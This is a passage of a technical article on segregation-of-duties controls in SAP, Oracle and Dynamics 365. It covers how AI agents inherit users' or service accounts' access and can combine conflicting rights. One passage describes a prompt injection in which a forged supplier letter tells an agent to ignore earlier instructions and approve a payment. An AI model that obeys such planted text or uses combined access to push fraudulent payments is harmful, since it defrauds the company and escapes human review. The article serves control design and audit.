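Access models return at most about 5,000 records by default. When a model reaches the limit, it finishes adding records for users already in the results but adds no new users. Each record is one path, so if each user has ten records, the results stop after about 500 users. An account missing from the results may therefore still have a conflict. An administrator can lower the limit, or let users override it to get the full results.

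A model's results are temporary. Each run overwrites the previous results without a confirmation prompt, and editing the model deletes them. This suits an administrator who is testing a new definition or an auditor who wants a snapshot.

To track conflicts over time, a company turns the model into a control. The control uses the same filters, but it can run on a schedule and creates lasting records called incidents. Someone investigates each incident and marks it "Accepted" if no action is necessary, "Remediate" if someone must act, or "Resolved" once someone has acted. Oracle has separate transaction models for checking what people have done with their access.

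These statuses record a person's judgment, and the tool doesn't remove any access. An investigator can mark George's incident "Resolved" while he still has the role, and the incident then disappears from the default list of pending incidents. "Closed" is stronger evidence that the conflict is gone, because the software sets it when a later run no longer finds the conflict. If George loses the role and gets it back, the next run reopens the old incident instead of creating a new one.

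Even a "Closed" status doesn't always mean that someone's access has changed. Christie warns that editing an Oracle entitlement or a global condition can close existing incidents automatically. If an administrator removes Payables Payment Creation from an entitlement by mistake, the next run may close the incidents that depended on it, although everyone still has the same rights. A sudden drop in open incidents is a reason to check whether the definitions changed.

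### The rules built into Dynamics 365 Finance

Microsoft's check has fewer parts than Oracle's. In Dynamics 365 Finance, roles contain duties, duties contain privileges, and privileges contain permissions for individual objects such as screens. Microsoft's *Describe security capabilities in finance and operations apps* gives the example of the duty "Maintain bank transactions", which contains the privileges to generate deposit slips and cancel payments.

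A segregation of duties rule names two duties that the same user should not have. The administrator also enters a severity and describes the risk and how the company reduces it. For the supplier and payment conflict, the two duties could be "Maintain vendor master" and "Maintain vendor payments". Microsoft supplies no standard ruleset, so a company has to write every rule itself. The system can't identify a risk that nobody has configured, as Dynamics Communities' *Segregation of Duties Reporting in Dynamics Finance & Operations* points out.

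The administrator has to start two checks after saving a rule, because saving doesn't run any test and Microsoft warns that existing roles and users may already violate the rule. One check looks for roles that contain both duties, and it tests only the selected rule. The other looks for users whose combined roles give them both duties.

After that, some checks run automatically. Microsoft's *Identify and resolve conflicts in segregation of duties* explains that the system won't let an administrator put two conflicting duties in the same role. If an administrator assigns a user a role that conflicts with one they already have, the system shows an error and withholds the new role until an administrator either denies the assignment or allows it and enters a reason. The system keeps a list of the conflicts administrators have allowed.

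Microsoft notes that its automatic conflict check does not currently cover users who receive roles through Active Directory groups. With these groups, an administrator gives a role to the group, and everyone in it gets the role. An account in two groups could therefore hold two conflicting duties without triggering an error.

A more basic weakness is that the rules look for duties and ignore what the duties contain. Alex Meyer, who helps lead the development of a competing tool, demonstrates this with two tests in 365 Community's *D365FO Security Myth*:

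- Meyer created a role, assigned every privilege in the system directly to it, and gave it to a user called Alicia. She could now do almost anything, but the check reported no conflict because her role contained no duties.
- Meyer then removed all the privileges from the two duties in a rule. The check still reported a user called Sara, although the duties no longer gave her any access.

Meyer has a commercial interest in the result, but the result follows from Microsoft's own description of the rules. Microsoft lets administrators assign privileges directly to roles, but advises them to use duties instead and to create a separate, narrow duty for each task. A company that follows this advice consistently will get more reliable results, because each duty then corresponds closely to something a user can do. Otherwise, the company has to either export the permissions of every role, combine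 them for each user, and compare them with its own conflict matrix, or buy a tool that does this.

Oracle's models avoid the problem in the first test if their filters list the dangerous privileges, because a filter matches a privilege in any role that contains it.

In January 2025 Microsoft released a preview of User security governance, which gives administrators additional features. One lists the roles that violate the rules, which helps administrators find a badly designed role before anyone receives it. According to Meyer, the new features detect conflicts by the same method as before. They also don't restrict system administrators, who bypass all security in Dynamics 365, as Dynamicspedia's *My first look at User Security Governance* (2025) explains. Anyone with that role can perform both sides of every rule, so a company has to review those accounts separately.

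The main differences between the three vendors' tools are:

| | SAP Access Control | Oracle Advanced Access Controls | Dynamics 365 Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit of analysis** | Actions and their permissions, grouped into functions | Roles, privileges or exact paths, often grouped into Oracle entitlements | Duties within roles |
| **Logic** | At least one usable action from every function in the risk | AND between levels, OR within a level, then conditions | Both duties named in the rule |
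| **Time of check** | On demand, in batches or in a simulation; with Risk Terminator, also when someone changes a role or assignment | On demand or on a schedule; also during role requests, if the company uses Oracle's request feature | On demand; also when someone changes a role or assigns one directly to a user |

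## AI assistants that act with the user's own rights

Access-risk tools test accounts, so their findings about an AI agent depend on whose account it uses. An embedded assistant usually works with delegated rights, meaning the rights of the employee using it. SAP and Oracle argue that a company's existing controls cover the assistant because it can't do anything the employee couldn't do.

### A request through Oracle AI Agent Studio

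Oracle's customers use AI Agent Studio to build and run agents inside Fusion Applications, Oracle's cloud business software. Oracle walks through a request in which a manager, John Smith, asks an agent for details about Jessica Lee, one of his staff.

1. John signs in. Oracle's identity service checks his credentials and issues tokens, which are pieces of data that prove who he is for the rest of the session.
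2. Fusion sets up his user context: his identity, his roles and privileges, and the limits on which records he can see. As a manager, he can see the people below him in the hierarchy.
3. He calls up the Team Management Agent, which works only because he already has permission to run it.
4. The agent obtains his user context from the session.
5. The agent checks the request against its guardrails and decides what to do.
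6. It calls the REST service for employee records, using John's context.
7. Fusion checks John's roles, privileges and data limits, and returns only the record he is allowed to see.
8. The agent displays the answer.

Fusion checks access rights in step 7, independently of the language model. A confusing or malicious request may lead the agent to query the wrong record in step 6, but Fusion will still deny access if John has no right to that record.

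An agent can also reach Fusion through Oracle Integration Cloud, a service that many companies already use to link their applications. The agent sends Integration Cloud a signed token that names the user. Integration Cloud reads the username, obtains a second token for that user and calls Fusion, which makes the same check as before. Oracle tested this with two users who each asked for the same worker's email address. The user from human resources received it. The user from supply chain management could run the integration but had no right to the worker records, so Fusion refused the request. This small test shows that the user's limits can still apply after two handovers, but it did not involve conflicting rights.

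The user's identity does not always reach Fusion. Oracle warns that the platform does not guarantee this, and that developers of custom tools may have to design this part themselves. If a tool connects to Fusion through a powerful technical account, Fusion checks that account's rights in step 7 and John's limits no longer apply. The same happens when a workflow runs on a schedule under a service account, because no user is signed in.

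### How SAP Joule passes on the user's identity

Joule works across several SAP applications, which may each have their own user accounts, so it has to show each application which user is making the request. It does this through principal propagation, in which one program calls another in the user's name instead of its own.

According to SAP, when a user opens Joule, SAP's identity service handles the login, often by passing it to the company's own login system, and then issues an access token for Joule. Joule looks up the user's roles to determine which functions they can use during the session. When the user asks for something, an SAP component called the Destination Service exchanges Joule's token for one that the target application will accept. Joule then calls the application in the user's name, and the response depends on what the user can access there.

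SAP also offers Joule Agents, which can pursue a goal through several steps without an instruction for each one. In a June compliance brief, SAP (2026) states that every Joule Agent has its own identity, and that the audit log attributes the agent's actions to that identity. When the agent acts for a person, it holds only a subset of that person's rights.

If *U* is the set of rights that the user holds and *A* is the set that the company allows the agent to use, the agent's delegated rights *D* are those that appear in both:

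*D* = *A* ∩ *U*

For example, an agent that may only display and change supplier records can't post an invoice, even for a user who can.

In a July 2026 webcast, SAP divides the enforcement into three checks (SAP, 2026). The first determines whether the user may use the agent at all. The second limits the agent's calls to rights that both the agent and the user have. In the third, the application applies its ordinary authorizations.

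According to the June brief, the system enforces these limits, but the July slides mark parts of the second check as roadmap items. SAP's architecture guide, *Agent Identity*, lists the enforcement point between an agent and its tools for release in the second half of 2026. Without it, the application should still limit the agent to the user's rights, but might not limit it to the narrower set. A company can test this by asking an agent to do something that the user is allowed to do but the agent isn't.

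Other vendors use similar designs. Workday also combines the user's permissions with the agent's allowed skills, according to *Setup Considerations*, a guide to agent security in its personnel and finance software. Guthrie writes in a Protiviti article, *What to Know Before Deploying AI Agents in Dynamics 365*, that Microsoft's own agents in Dynamics 365 rely on the permissions of the user who calls them.

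### When the existing controls are enough

SAP argues that Joule Agents operate inside existing controls, with the same roles, approval steps and logs as human users. Oracle similarly stresses that its agents run inside the Fusion security boundary.

Part of this argument follows from SAP's test for a violation, which requires a usable action from every function in the risk. Suppose the delegated rights *D* contain such a set of actions. Since *D* is a subset of the user's rights *U*, the user also holds those actions and violates the same risk. So if the user has no conflict, the agent can't have one while it acts for that user.

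Carla, for example, can change supplier records in one company code but can't post invoices anywhere. An agent acting with her rights can't post an invoice either, however she words the request and whatever instructions it finds in a document.

The proof requires that the user has no conflict, which a clean report does not guarantee. If the ruleset omits a web service, as Oracle's ready-made models did for suppliers until 2020, the tool may miss a conflict that a clerk has only through that service. Few accounts clerks write programs to call a web service, but an assistant can let the clerk use the overlooked right by typing a sentence.

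The proof also covers only one system at a time, because the ruleset that cleared the user may know nothing about their rights elsewhere.

If the user already has a conflict, the result depends on which rights the agent shares. Ben can both change suppliers and post invoices in company 2000. Here is what three different agents could do for him there:

| What the company allows the agent to do | What the agent can do for Ben | Result |
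|---|---|---|
| Display suppliers and invoices | Display suppliers and invoices | No conflict |
| Change suppliers | Change suppliers | No conflict |
| Change suppliers and post invoices | Change suppliers and post invoices | Conflict |

The second row shows that narrowing an agent's rights can stop it from combining a user's conflicting rights. *D* is a subset of both *A* and *U*, so an agent whose allowed rights are free of conflicts can't combine conflicting rights for any single user, including Ben. Oracle suggests checking agents' capabilities against the same segregation of duties rules that the company uses for human roles.

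This safeguard applies to one agent at a time. Ben could ask one agent to change a supplier's bank account and another to post the supplier's invoice. Neither agent would have conflicting rights, but Ben could still use both of his by working through the two agents. In AI Agent Studio, a supervisor agent can split a request among several worker agents that each have their own tools, so a company has to check the tools of the whole team together.

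### A conflict one request away

Ben has had conflicting access rights for years and may never have used them together. Suppose he looks after supplier records and a colleague normally posts the invoices. When a supplier sends a letter with new bank details and an overdue invoice, Ben enters the new details and forwards the invoice to his colleague, who reads it and may notice that something is wrong.

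With an assistant, Ben can attach both documents and write, "Update the bank details and post the invoice." The assistant calls one service for each task, and SAP approves both calls because Ben has both rights. Nobody has given Ben or the assistant any new access, but the colleague no longer sees the invoice, because only habit had kept the two duties separate.

Oracle acknowledges in its advice on agent security that segregation of duties can break down when an agent chains together steps that users normally take on separate screens, even if each call is valid. One of its examples is creating a supplier and approving a payment. This qualifies the argument that existing controls are enough, because they can check each call correctly and still allow the whole sequence.

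An article in Security Boulevard (2026), from a vendor of access-control software, makes the same point about Joule. The effort of moving between transactions and typing in data used to limit some conflicts in practice, and Joule removes it. Guthrie also warns that agents inherit users' conflicts and can act on them faster and more consistently than people. Newer versions of Dynamics 365 support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use other software. With MCP switched on, an agent can move through the Dynamics screens and carry out actions as a user would.

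The assistant seems to make less difference to deliberate fraud than the vendors' warnings about speed suggest. If an employee like Ben wanted to steal $4,800, spending five more minutes on a few extra screens would hardly deter him.

The greater danger is probably an honest employee who is deceived or careless. If the letter with the new bank details is a forgery, the assistant helps Ben complete the whole fraud for the forger. The forger may also try to instruct the assistant directly. Oracle gives the example of text that instructs an agent to ignore its earlier instructions and approve a payment. The application refuses if the user has no right to approve payments, but the instruction may succeed if the user can both approve payments and change suppliers, unless the company requires a person to confirm the action.

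Assistants can also weaken a previously adequate mitigating control. Ben's company accepted his conflict because the finance director compares changes to bank accounts with the suppliers' letters every month. That may have been reasonable when Ben made three changes a month and posted no invoices. If he now uses an assistant to make forty changes and post the related invoices, the director has much more to check, and the money may be gone before the review.

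Neither Oracle nor Guthrie gives figures for how often employees use their conflicting access rights with and without an assistant, so the size of this effect is unknown. A company could measure it by comparing its records from before and after introducing an assistant.

### How many users have conflicts, and how few use them

The number of conflicting rights that an assistant could use varies greatly between organizations. The City of College Station's *Segregation of Duties within ERP Role-Based Access* (2024), an audit by a city in Texas, found at least one conflict for 128 users, about 27% of the 470 active accounts in the city's ERP system, Tyler Munis. Nobody had audited users' privileges since the city introduced the system in 2015. Employees had kept rights from earlier duties, and administrators gave new employees the same roles as their predecessors, which passed on old conflicts.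 The 27% may overstate the danger, because the auditors mainly examined one of four layers of access, and another layer can stop a user from exercising a right.

*An Activity-Based Model for Separation of Duty* (2008) reports a lower share in a much larger organization, where 7,047 of 90,287 users (about 8%) could perform both activities in at least one of the 437 pairs the paper defines as conflicting. The analysis treats each of the organization's 67 applications separately, so the figure leaves out conflicts between applications.

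Some organizations appear to have no users with conflicting access. Durham County Internal Audit's *SAP Identity and Access Management* (2025) reviewed all 187 employees of a North Carolina county who could enter or approve financial transactions in SAP, and found no evidence of it. The county reviews its users' roles at least once a year. The auditors also note that the system prevents an employee from both initiating and approving the same transaction. This control is useful, but it wouldn't necessarily stop someone from changing a supplier's bank account and then paying the supplier, because those are two different transactions.

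Good figures on how many people *use* their conflicting access rights are harder to find. Compact's *The lessons learned from did-do analytics on SAP*, an article for auditors, describes a company where 2,000 users can create both a purchase order and an invoice, but only one has done both. The example is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it shows why a company might stop worrying about a long list of conflicts.

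The article also explains why use is hard to measure. SAP's usage statistics often go back only two or three months, and they show that a user started a transaction but not what they did in it. An employee may have opened the screen for changing suppliers just to look up an address. To find out whether someone used both rights in the same case, an auditor has to link the records of supplier changes, orders, invoices and payments.

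Surveys of access rights suggest that people leave most of them unused. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports on a 2026 study of 2.4 million workers by Cyera Research and Oso, which sells tools for managing agents' permissions. The workers left 96% of their permissions unused over 90 days. E3 Magazine, writing about a pilot of an SAP access tool at the engineering company Renk, reports that users don't need around 75% of their authorizations.

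Both figures come from someone promoting a product, and a 90-day period misses work that happens once a year. Neither figure measures segregation of duties conflicts. But an employee has to use at least two particular rights to exercise a conflict, so if most rights go unused, most conflicts probably do too. A company therefore has a practical reason to remove unused rights before it introduces an assistant, since few employees would miss them.

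### One agent for two employees

Conflicts can also arise between employees whose own access rights are set correctly. Suppose Hana can create suppliers but not approve payments, and her manager Ivan can approve payments but not create suppliers. Their company gives them both the same purchasing agent, which can do either task.

On Monday, Hana receives a registration form from Norwell Consulting, a company that exists only on paper. She asks the agent to check the form and create the supplier. The agent finds the form complete, the system confirms that Hana has the right to create suppliers, and the agent creates the record for Norwell.

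On Thursday, Ivan asks the agent which invoices are ready for approval. The agent lists one from Norwell for $4,800 and says that the supplier is registered and its details are complete. Ivan tells the agent to approve the payment, and the system confirms that he is allowed to.

On Monday the agent's delegated rights let it create suppliers, and on Thursday they let it approve payments. Neither set of rights contained a conflict by itself, but the two combined did. No check covers both sets, because each request arrives in a different person's name.

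Stricter rules for human users would not help. A static rule prevents anyone from holding two conflicting rights, while a dynamic rule may let someone hold both but not use them in the same case. *Role-Based Access Controls* (2009) explains that a system can enforce static rules by looking only at roles, but needs the user's ID as well to enforce dynamic ones. Here the IDs belong to Hana and Ivan, so the purchase passes under either kind of rule. The system would have to check the agent's ID too in order to detect that the agent took part in both steps.

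Whether this is a real breach depends on what Ivan does. If he opens the invoice, asks who ordered the work and looks into the supplier himself, two people have examined the purchase and the agent has only saved them some typing. If he relies on the agent's summary, his approval adds little, because the same agent has judged the supplier both times and may repeat a mistake. The agent had less power than an employee with both rights, because it could not have paid Norwell without a request from Ivan, but it could still influence both decisions.

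The forged form might also affect Ivan's session directly. SAP's July webcast lists memory among agent features, and an agent that remembers Hana's conversation could bring false information from it into Ivan's conversation. Keeping each user's conversations separate prevents this. But if the agent copied text from the form into the supplier record on Monday, it may read that text again on Thursday.

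### What the logs record about the agent

SAP's compliance brief describes an audit trail that should make the agent's role visible. For each action, the log identifies the agent, the permissions it had at the time, what it did or tried to do, and the user it was acting for. The entries for Norwell might look like this:

| Day | Agent | Acting for | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Purchasing agent | Hana | Create supplier Norwell Consulting | Permitted |
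| Thursday | Purchasing agent | Ivan | Approve payment of $4,800 to Norwell Consulting | Permitted |

An auditor who groups the entries by user finds one harmless action for each person, but grouping them by agent shows that the same agent took part in both steps for the same supplier. SAP promises in its brief to record this information but describes no test that would look for the pattern. A company would have to run that search itself, and a busy purchasing agent would produce a match for almost every new supplier. The matches are more useful if the company focuses on large payments, or on suppliers that no one has checked independently of the agent.

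Workday's audit report similarly distinguishes what a user did from what an agent did on the user's behalf. This depends on each username permanently identifying one person. College Station's auditors found that the city could reassign an old user ID after 12 weeks, which makes it harder to tell from a log who was responsible.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants that affect several people, finds that existing systems can record whose authority an agent is using. Its tasks for future work include resolving conflicts between the people an agent serves.

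In Oracle Fusion, an agent's actions carry the token of the user running it. An auditor who wants to know what the agent contributed also has to check the records in AI Agent Studio, where a monitoring screen shows each session as a timeline of steps and tool calls. But Oracle says the screen hides what ordinary users typed and what the agent answered, for privacy and security. To find a particular user's session, an administrator normally needs that user to send a file from their browser. This works for a technical fault but is awkward in a fraud investigation, where the user may be a suspect.

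Administrators may be able to get the text from a custom report instead. *AI Agent Audit Report*, a March 2026 post on Oracle's customer forum, offers two, one of which lists users' questions and the agent's answers. Oracle also recommends logging the identity behind each request, the account that carried it out and any approvals, and matching these records with Fusion's own audit data. For the Norwell payment, the auditor would need the agent's answer to Ivan on Thursday to see whether he knew anything about the supplier that the agent hadn't told him.

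## Agents that reach ERP systems through connectors and service accounts

An assistant that works inside an employee's session can do no more than the employee can. Many agents have no such session. They run overnight, react to incoming email, or use a login that somebody stored months earlier. Their access depends on the account behind the connector, which may have far more rights than the person making the request.

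### Whose name and whose rights

A company can give an agent its own account. Microsoft's *Secured and Governed your AI Agents* (2026) introduces a preview of this feature for Dataverse, the database behind many of Microsoft's business applications. An administrator registers the agent with Entra, Microsoft's identity service, creates a matching user in Dataverse and gives that user a security role. In Microsoft's example, a sales agent can update leads and record its outreach but can't open unrelated tables. Its changes are logged under its own name, and only its own roles determine what it can access.

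The announcement lists "separate duties" as a benefit, by which it means that administrators can tell the agent's activity from that of people and other programs. This helps an auditor, but it isn't segregation of duties, because an agent with its own identity can still hold conflicting access rights.

One agent may also need several accounts. Microsoft's account reconciliation agent has one in Dataverse and another in Dynamics 365 Finance, with different roles in each, so a review of the Finance account covers only part of the agent's access.

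In a second arrangement, the agent uses a shared service account. According to Microsoft's instructions for connecting outside software to Dynamics 365 Finance, the administrator registers the program and links it to one user ID, whose rights then apply to the program's calls. Microsoft recommends a dedicated account with the correct permissions for the work, but its worked example uses the Admin user, so a company that copies the example gives its agent an administrator's rights.

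AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that many early AI integrations sent every request to SAP through one shared service user. SAP then can't check or record which person made the request. Suppose Carla, who can't post invoices, asks such an agent to post one. SAP accepts the request because the service account may post invoices. If Hana and Ivan use the same agent to create a supplier and pay it, the log lists both actions under one technical name. A ruleset can find this conflict because one account holds both rights, but only if the analysis includes service accounts.

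An agent can also use one employee's stored login. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents, the person who builds an agent can connect a tool with their own credentials. According to Microsoft, the tool then signs in as that person when a colleague uses the agent. Suppose Ben, who can both change suppliers and post invoices in company 2000, builds an invoice agent this way and shares it with Carla. She can now post invoices through it, but SAP records them under Ben's name, so a review of Carla's account finds nothing wrong.

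Copilot Studio lets agents use their makers' credentials by default. An administrator can block this, and the change takes effect almost immediately for every agent in the environment. But agents that run in the background then fail, because no user is present to sign in. A company that relies on overnight agents therefore has a reason to keep allowing makers' credentials.

An agent that starts on a schedule or when an email arrives needs an account too, and it is easy to forget whose account that is. Oracle's *Email Trigger in Workflow Agents* describes a workflow that creates suppliers:

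1. Someone emails a data file to a company mailbox, and a mail rule moves the message to a special folder.
2. The agent checks the folder every few minutes and reads the file.
3. It creates a supplier record in Fusion with the name and tax details from the file.
4. It emails the new supplier's ID, or an error message, back to the sender.

Fusion applies the rights of the employee who set up the email account in AI Agent Studio. If that was Hana, the workflow uses her rights for every new supplier, even while she is on vacation. The sender doesn't need a Fusion account, so the fictitious Norwell Consulting could register itself unless the mail rule or a later check stops it. Oracle's example doesn't include a step for a person to approve the supplier, though a company could add one.

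Oracle's workflows can also run on a schedule under a service account. According to Oracle's *Triggers*, whoever sets up the schedule needs a special permission, so a reviewer can ask the people who hold it about unattended runs.

Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* states that Copilot Studio triggers sign in with the maker's credentials and warns that other users may be able to act through them. According to a Microsoft notice reposted by itelio, a preview starting on July 30, 2026 lets triggers use an end user's credentials instead. Existing triggers continue to work as before, so a company has to check which credentials each one uses.

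| How the agent gets access | Name in the target system | Rights that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Its own account | The agent | The agent's roles |
| Shared service account | The service account | The service account's, whoever is asking |
| One user's stored login | The user who stored it | That user's, whoever is asking |
| Scheduled or email-triggered run | A service account, or an employee involved in the setup | Those of that account, even if no user is present |

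### A few tools for almost every screen

An account's rights set the upper limit on what an agent can do in the ERP system, but a connector may expose only a few of those rights. The Dynamics 365 ERP MCP server, a program that offers the system's data and operations to agents as tools, exposes nearly all of them.

The first version of Microsoft's Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for Dynamics 365 ERP, from 2025, had 13 fixed tools, including "Find approved vendors", "Match invoice" and "Submit invoice to workflow". The current version instead has general tools for operating the software. According to Microsoft's *Evolving the Dynamics 365 ERP Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, these tools can reach hundreds of thousands of functions across tens of thousands of forms (the ERP system's screens). Cloud Wars reports a later Microsoft figure of 650,000 actions.

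Microsoft divides the tools into three groups. Data tools find, create, update and delete records. Form tools let the agent use the same forms as employees, but the agent receives a description of each form instead of a picture of the screen. Action tools run code that developers have made available to agents.

An agent might use the form tools to change a supplier's bank account as follows. The exact steps depend on how the company has set up its forms.

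1. The agent calls the tool for finding menu items and searches for "vendors".
2. It opens the menu item that leads to the supplier list.
3. It filters the list and selects the chair supplier's row.
4. It finds the control for bank accounts and clicks it.
5. It enters the new account number and saves the form.

To approve an invoice, the agent uses the same tools with a different menu item and button. The tool names therefore give almost no information about the agent's access, because "click a control" can mean opening an address or posting a payment.

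The security role limits what the agent can see and do. A search for menu items returns only those the role allows, and an open form includes only the fields and buttons the role permits. The agent can't get around this by guessing a name, because the system rejects direct calls to anything outside the role. If the role covers supplier records but not payments, the agent can change the bank account in step 5 but can't approve the invoice.

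Microsoft also blocks agents from some administrative forms, whatever their role allows, including the forms for assigning roles to users and configuring segregation of duties. An agent can't use these forms to give itself another role or delete a segregation-of-duties rule it breaks. The block applies to forms, so a company should test separately whether the data tools can change the same settings.

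Another control limits which agent platforms may connect. By default, only Copilot Studio and Microsoft's programming tool Visual Studio Code can connect, and an administrator has to add any others. The control doesn't limit what an agent on an approved platform can do.

A connector with one fixed operation works very differently. Let *R* be the set of functions that the account's role allows, and *F* the set of functions that the connector's fixed tools perform. Through that connector, the agent can use only the functions in both sets:

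*R* ∩ *F*

If the only tool is "Submit invoice to workflow", *F* has one member, and the agent can use this connector only to submit invoices, even with the Admin account. With the general tools, it can use nearly all of *R*. If someone then adds a duty to its role, the agent can use the new functions without any change to its list of tools.

A ruleset tests *R* in both cases. For the agent with one fixed tool, the ruleset may report dozens of conflicts that the agent can't use. Calling them false positives is risky because the account still has the rights. Any other program that uses the same login can use them, and so can the agent if someone later gives it a broader tool.

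### Oracle's hand-over from agent to integration to Fusion

Oracle's connection through Integration Cloud avoids a shared account by passing the user's name along. Oracle describes the setup and the hand-over, here with Hana as the user:

1. An administrator creates a pair of matching keys. The private key goes into AI Agent Studio, and the public certificate goes into Integration Cloud's identity domain, the directory that manages its logins.
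2. Hana asks an agent for something that requires an integration. AI Agent Studio signs a statement that names her, using the private key.
3. The identity domain checks the signature against the certificate and issues an access token for Integration Cloud.
4. Integration Cloud reads Hana's username from the token. She also needs a role there that lets her run integrations.
5. Integration Cloud uses a separately configured application, with its own keys, to obtain a token for Fusion in Hana's name.
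6. Fusion validates the token and makes its usual check of Hana's rights.

Both halves of this chain identify the user by username, so the username must belong to the same person in each. Oracle recommends keeping Integration Cloud and Fusion in one identity domain. If they are in different domains, Hana needs an account with the same username in both. If her username belonged to someone else in Fusion's domain, Fusion would apply that person's rights. The keys in step 5 also need protection, because anyone who controls them could in principle request a token in another user's name.

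When Fusion refused a request in Oracle's test, the agent showed the user only a generic error message. The refusal appeared in the tool's run details. An administrator who hears that an agent is broken should check those details before giving the agent more access.

This protection covers only one connection. The same agent may also have custom tools, and Oracle cautions that these may not preserve the user's identity. An agent could look up a supplier through Integration Cloud as Hana, then change that supplier's record through a custom tool that signs in with a technical account. Fusion would check Hana's rights for the first call and the technical account's rights for the second.

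A company therefore has to check each tool. It can repeat Oracle's test by asking for something as a user who has no right to it. If the request succeeds, the tool is probably using another account. Oracle's *Access Requirements for AI Agent Studio* also names a privilege required to create tools for external REST services, so the company can look up which employees have it and may have built such tools.

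### SAP's agent identities and its terms for outside agents

SAP stores agents and people in the same Identity Directory and gives each a Global User ID, which links their identities across applications. One service copies agents' records and role assignments to the connected applications, and another defines what each agent may do. The common ID should make it easier to collect an agent's rights from several systems, but someone still has to combine and test those rights.

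Agents from other vendors can connect through SAP's Agent Gateway using Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agent communication. Suppose an outside purchasing agent requests the status of an order in S/4HANA. It signs in through SAP's identity service, and the gateway checks whether it may contact SAP's own procurement agent. If so, the gateway forwards the request. The outside agent never receives a login for S/4HANA, so a reviewer who searches that system for an account in its name may find none. To learn what the outside agent can do, the reviewer has to check both the gateway's policies and the SAP agent's rights.

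SAP also restricts outside agents by contract. On April 27, 2026, it published an API Policy for the interfaces that other software uses to call its products. Version 4.2026a prohibits using these interfaces with AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls", except through a route that SAP has endorsed for this purpose (SAP, 2026). Customers may not bypass the rule with a proxy, a gateway or their own code.

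SAP's executives and documents have sometimes described the endorsed routes differently. Techzine reports that Thomas Saueressig, SAP's chief customer officer, called A2A through Joule the only way for agents to connect. But SAP's slides about the policy say that customers can use any third-party AI platform that connects through an endorsed architecture with protocols such as A2A and MCP (SAP, 2026). *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (Tredger, 2026) reports that chief technology officer Philipp Herzig also described an open strategy for outside agents in October.

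Under SAP's written guidance, customers may run third-party MCP servers if they follow the API Policy in full, authenticate every connection and meet SAP's security requirements. SAP also offers its own MCP Gateway as a managed alternative. It does not automatically endorse its own components for access to its application interfaces. For example, it warns that its MCP adapter for custom applications is not an endorsed route to them.

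SAP can monitor calls and suspend access, but it says in the slides that there are no automatic blocks and that it will discuss a case with the customer first. An agent with a valid service account may therefore be able to make calls that the policy prohibits, so the company still has to include that account in its analysis of access rights.

SAP also requires an MCP server to exchange the user's token for a new one rather than forward it. The new token names the agent, keeps the user's identity and covers only the permissions the tool needs. Forwarding the original would give the server and every agent behind it all of the user's permissions.

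AWS describes a similar exchange for its own SAP connector. Entra issues a token for SAP, and SAP uses the email address in it to find the employee's account. The setup has worked if SAP's Security Audit Log shows the employee's name instead of a service account. This solves the shared-account problem, but an auditor can't tell from the employee's name alone which agent made the call. The auditor also needs the agent's identity in the token, as SAP requires, or the connector's own logs.

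### From a list of tools to a ruleset

Testing an agent for conflicting access rights takes more than identifying the right account. SAP's ruleset lists transactions, apps and services, while the agent's settings list tools, so someone has to work out what each tool calls and find the matching action and permission.

Suppose a company gives a payables agent its own SAP account, which can change suppliers and post invoices in company code 2000. The agent has three tools, invented here for illustration:

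| Tool | What it calls | Matching action in the ruleset | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change supplier bank details | The OData service for suppliers | That service, listed in the same function as FK02 | Change supplier records in 2000 |
| Post supplier invoice | The OData service for invoices | That service, which belongs in the same function as FB60 | Post invoices in 2000 |
| Update any record | Any OData service that the connector allows | Every service that the account can use for updates | Depends on the record |

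The company's ruleset defines changing suppliers and posting invoices as a conflict. Its supplier function lists FK02 and the supplier service, but its invoice function lists only FB60. Nobody has added the invoice service. The test then runs as follows:

1. For the supplier function, the account can start the supplier service and has permission to change records.
2. For the invoice function, the account can't start FB60, because the agent doesn't use screens.
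3. The account has no complete action from the invoice function, so the tool reports no conflict.

The agent can still change a supplier's bank account and post that supplier's invoice. A permission-level analysis doesn't detect this conflict. The account has permission to post invoices, but the analysis checks that permission only for the actions listed in the function, and the account can't start the only action listed.

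In this ruleset, the risk produces 2 × 1 = 2 rules, and neither matches the agent. If an administrator adds the invoice service and regenerates the rules, the risk produces 2 × 2 = 4 rules. The rule that combines the two services matches the agent, so the conflict appears in the report even though the agent's rights have not changed.

A tool that can update any record does not correspond to any one entry in the ruleset. Removing the tool for bank details would achieve little, because the agent could make the same change with the general tool. The company has to list every service the connector allows and compare the list with the service account's rights.

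AWS lets administrators restrict its SAP connector to particular interfaces by full name or by prefix. Full names are easier to compare with a ruleset, because a prefix may also admit unintended interfaces. Separate settings control whether the agent can read, create, update or delete records. AWS's setup example turns on all four, although its suggested test only reads sales orders.

SAP's MCP Gateway can also create tools from remote function calls (RFCs), an older way for other software to run code inside an SAP system. An RFC is not one of the four kinds of action that a function can contain. A company could test for the underlying authorization as a critical permission, but this would flag every account that has it, even those without a conflicting right.

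SAP also plans to let customers combine several interfaces into one tool. A tool called "Set up supplier" could then create the supplier and post its first invoice. Whoever prepares the mapping has to list every call that a tool makes, because the tool's name and description may cover only one.

Dynamics 365 needs less translation for the form tools because Microsoft's segregation of duties rules test the same roles that limit the agent. Custom action tools need more care, because a developer writes the code and links it to a menu item that controls who may run it. If an administrator adds the privilege for that menu item directly to the agent's role, outside any duty, the agent can use the tool but Microsoft's check ignores that privilege, as it did with Alicia's role.

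## Why separate rulesets miss conflicts that span several systems

Adding an agent's tools to the right functions makes testing a single account more reliable. But an agent that works across several systems usually has an account in each, and each system may have its own ruleset that tests only the account in that system.

### One agent with three accounts

Suppose a company has a payables agent register suppliers, enter their invoices and pay them. The company keeps supplier records in a cloud procurement system, invoices in its ERP system and payments on its bank's online platform. Each system has its own administrator, who creates an account for the agent and gives it only the rights for that part of the job.

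| System | Agent's account | What the account can do | Conflicts in that system's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement system | SVC-PROC-07 | Create a supplier; change a supplier's bank details | 0 |
| ERP system | PAYAGENT | Enter an invoice on a screen; post one through a web service; import invoices from a file | 0 |
| Banking platform | API-2291 | Release a single payment; release a batch of payments | 0 |

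All three zeros are correct, because each account covers only one duty. But the systems exchange data, so the agent can take a fake supplier all the way to payment:

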